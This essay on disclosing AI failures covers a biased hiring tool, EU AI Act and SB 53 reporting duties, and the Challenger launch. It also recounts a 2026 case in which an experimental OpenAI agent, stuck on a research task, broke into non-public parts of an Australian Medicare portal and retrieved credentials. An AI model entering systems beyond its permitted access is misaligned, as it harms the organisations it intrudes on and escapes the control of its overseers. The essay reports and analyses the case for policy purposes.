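| Board | From January to June, our hiring software rejected 30% of qualified applicants aged 50 or over and 15% of younger ones, and we don't yet know why. This probably cost about 30 older people an interview, and it may be illegal discrimination. Please approve two extra recruiters so that we can keep the software switched off. |
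| Regulator | From January to June, version 4.2 of this system rejected 60 of 200 qualified applicants aged 50 or over and 120 of 800 younger ones. We learned this on 3 July, suspended the system and told its provider the same day. We don't yet know the cause and will send you what we find by 18 July. |
| Affected person | Software helped us decide not to interview you in March. From January to June, it rejected 30 of every 100 qualified people aged 50 or over and 15 of every 100 younger ones, and we don't yet know why. A recruiter will read your application again by 31 July, and you can send her anything you want her to consider. |
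| Public | From January to June, software we used rejected 30 of every 100 qualified applicants aged 50 or over and 15 of every 100 younger ones. We have stopped using it, and recruiters are re-reading the applications it rejected from people aged 50 or over. We don't yet know the cause, or whether other employers have the same problem. |

The five messages differ mainly in what the overseer asks of each recipient or offers them. A version number helps an engineer find the fault but is no use to a rejected applicant, who wants to know whether she still has a chance. The overseer should give every recipient the same dates and the same figure for the gap, and tell them all that nobody knows the cause. An overseer may be tempted to tell engineers about "serious bias" and the board about "some variation between age groups". To avoid this, the overseer can read the five messages side by side and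 ask whether any recipient would feel misled on seeing the others.

The person who can suspend the tool has to hear about the problem first, because the tool will go on rejecting people until it is suspended. The public announcement can wait a few days, so that applicants don't learn from a newspaper what happened to them.

### What EU law requires along the chain

The AI Act would require some of these messages. Providers would have to inform deployers, and both would have to inform regulators and affected people.

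| Article | Who tells whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider tells deployer | The system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks, and how to oversee it | In the instructions for use |
| 26(7) | Employer tells workers and their representatives | That it will use the system on them | Before using it |
| 26(11) | Deployer tells affected people | That they are subject to the system | No stated deadline |
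| 26(5), risk | Deployer tells provider or distributor, and regulator | That normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Without undue delay, while suspending use |
| 26(5), serious incident | Deployer tells provider, then importer or distributor and regulator | What happened | Immediately |
| 73 | Provider tells regulator | A serious incident | Within 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 in some cases |
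| 86 | Deployer tells an affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request |

Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand and that cover, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A provider that had tested the hiring tool by age should therefore have passed on the results. The European Commission's published text of Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend the system once it has "reason to consider" that normal use may present a risk. The deployer doesn't need proof, and the panel's figures would surely be reason enough.

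The hiring tool could also have caused a serious incident, even though nobody was physically hurt. The definition, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and EU law prohibits age discrimination at work. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident. It has at most 15 days to do so, counted from the day it learned of the incident or, in some cases, the day the deployer did. A two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure and to "widespread" infringements, which can include unlawful harm to people in several member states. The two-day limit might therefore apply to a tool that many European employers use.

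The report would normally go to a national authority. But if the provider had also developed the general-purpose model the tool runs on, the EU's AI Office would supervise it and receive incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reporting is meant to be an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. An authority with reports from 20 employers can see a fault in the product where a single employer may see only 60 rejections.

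These rules require the least disclosure to the affected person. Article 26(7) and (11) require notice that a system is in use, but not that it has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Article 86* summarises a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation, but a rejected applicant has to ask for it, and she has little reason to ask if she doesn't know about the age gap. The message to her in the example therefore goes further than these articles require.

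BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, still calls the right a crucial step forward, and argues that the GDPR's definition of an explanation applies to it. That would help applicants, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-check case in February 2025 that a company can't satisfy the GDPR by handing over a complex formula. The court suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

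None of the duties in the table clearly applies to the hiring tool yet. Articles 13 and 26 take effect for listed uses such as hiring on 2 December 2027. The start date for Articles 73 and 86 is less clear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, but these two articles are in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, they have applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives.

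However, Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, arguably no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk, so Articles 73 and 86 would not yet cover any. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties that legislators planned to delay, though it wrote this before they adopted the amendment. This second reading seems better, but a provider that discovers discrimination now would be unwise to rely on it. Discrimination law and the GDPR already apply under either reading.

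### What developers of the most capable models publish

A hiring tool may run on a general-purpose model from another company, and developers of the most capable models report risk in documents such as system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a new model and describes the developer's tests, the results and the safeguards it added. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous the model is overall. For example, in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic judged the risk that its models' own actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Research on probability words suggests that two readers could take that phrase to mean quite different numbers.

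California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of this reporting compulsory. As enacted, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a capable model trained with less computing can fall outside it. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and can do so in a system card. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models internally.

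Developers must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The state keeps the reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

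The EU imposes a similar duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it.

There seems to be no published test of whether a hospital manager or a recruiter can make a better decision after reading a current system card. The closest evidence is *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), for which Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people about model cards, the shorter forerunners of system cards. Some were analysts who used AI models at work without training in the field. The researchers started from the observation that model cards mainly suit specialists, and explored interactive versions as a remedy. They collected opinions and observations but did not measure decisions.

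Most non-specialists probably can't use system cards unaided. The cards can be very long (Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages), and many of the results come from tests that only specialists know. They also describe a general model, not the product built on it, so a recruiter could read every page and not learn whether her hiring tool treats older applicants fairly. The tool's own instructions under Article 13 should be more useful to her. System cards can still help her indirectly if journalists, regulators and outside assessors read them and warn the public about problems.

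### Why warnings fail to travel upward

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings, rubber seals that stopped hot gas from leaking through the rockets' joints. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature at the coldest previous launch.

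NASA managers on the conference call attacked the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and reversed it, although their engineers still objected. A joint failed after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about the argument.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blames the way the engineers presented their evidence. They sent NASA 13 charts, none of which showed seal damage against temperature for every flight. They discussed damage on one flight at 53°F and another at 75°F, which made temperature look irrelevant. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster later looked at every flight and found heat damage to the seals on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

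The hiring tool could mislead an overseer in the same way. If she looked only at the qualified people it had rejected, she would find 120 younger applicants and 60 older ones, and might conclude that age was not a problem. She would see the gap only if she also counted the people it had accepted.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, but each time the shuttle had returned safely. Engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers were following their usual rules, not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Those rules gave more weight to numbers than to an engineer's unquantified worry about the cold.

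Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, and three co-authors later rejected Tufte's account. They argued that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' case and assumed they had temperature data that they lacked. If so, nobody could have drawn the decisive chart that night. Tufte's advice to show all the cases is still sound and takes little effort to follow. But Vaughan better explains why the engineers had to prove that a launch was dangerous, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. The managers who failed to pass the objection on might also have failed to pass on a better chart.

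Warnings can disappear even if each manager is fairly conscientious. If warnings have to pass through four levels and each level passes on 80% of those it receives, only 41% will reach the top (0.8⁴). An organisation can reduce this loss by letting overseers go directly to someone who can stop the system, and by requiring managers to report unresolved objections along with their decisions. SB 53 similarly requires the largest developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers.

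### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

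The government learned of this in September. The timeline comes mainly from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian, describes the contacts with the signals directorate and OpenAI.

| Australian date, 2026 | What happened |
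|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
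| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator hear of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice what its agent had done, then knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. With a 15-day limit starting on 12 August, the agency would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Better monitoring of the agent could have saved much more time.

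OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had treated gaps in the evidence as a reason to hold off on a warning, much as decision-makers on the night before the Challenger launch treated them as a reason not to postpone it, despite the danger.

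The extra weeks didn't produce a reliable account either. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In the statement that Gibson quotes, published on 28 September, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, and had also run commands and written files. On 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had assured the public that the system was not "in any way compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). His description of the impact as "relatively minor" was better supported, since OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

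The government caused part of the delay, because the agency's security staff took 12 days to get in touch after OpenAI offered to brief them. OpenAI could have avoided some of the delay by contacting the signals directorate or a senior official as well as a public inbox. Kwon told the inquiry that the company should use several channels to inform more than one part of a government.

Neither law described above would clearly have required a report. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and SB 53's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Both laws can therefore miss events that do little damage but reveal a dangerous weakness, like the scorched seals on space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and it would learn more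 from a rule that covered unauthorised access even when nobody was hurt.

### What does prompt disclosure cost?

False alarms are the most obvious drawback of reporting immediately. Suppose a developer's monitoring flags 1,000 suspicious agent actions in a month, of which 50 are real breaches. If the developer reports them all immediately and outside agencies spend two hours dismissing each false alarm, the agencies will waste 1,900 hours, about a year's work for one person. They may also stop reading the reports carefully. If one day of checking removes 90% of the false alarms, the developer will send 145 reports, about a third of them real. That improvement seems to justify a day's delay, but a month's delay is much harder to defend.

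Article 73 of the AI Act offers a sensible compromise by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. In the first report, the sender should state which facts it has confirmed and when it will send the next report. If OpenAI had written in August that it was still checking whether the model had taken credentials, the agency could have changed its passwords as a precaution.

A developer should normally tell the affected organisation about a vulnerability privately, and tell the public once it is fixed, because publishing it earlier could help attackers. But security is no reason to delay warning the organisation. In the Medicare case, the delay left the portal exposed to anyone else who found the same way in. Even a late warning was valuable. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

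A report may also contain applicants' personal details or a company's trade secrets, which can legitimately be left out of the public version. Regulators can receive the full report in confidence, as under SB 53, but the public then has to trust them to act on it. Narrow redactions are easier to accept if someone outside the company can object to them, as METR can at Anthropic.

Legal exposure is probably the hardest deterrent to reporting to remove, because a frank early report can become evidence against its author. An employer that tells a regulator about 60 rejected older applicants may help them sue. After OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, the government set up a task force to examine whether the company had broken the law. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and each notice could lead to a claim. A company that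 expects punishment for reporting, and thinks nobody else will find out, has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

Aviation regulators have reduced this problem while still enforcing their rules. In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. An AI reporting law could similarly lower penalties for prompt reports and raise them for concealment, while still letting injured people claim compensation.

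Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting. Anthropic added that it would have notified the government of such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). This is an easy claim for a competitor to make, and Anthropic's own agents have broken into other organisations' websites. A legal deadline would let a regulator check whether companies keep such promises, at least for incidents the companies detect.
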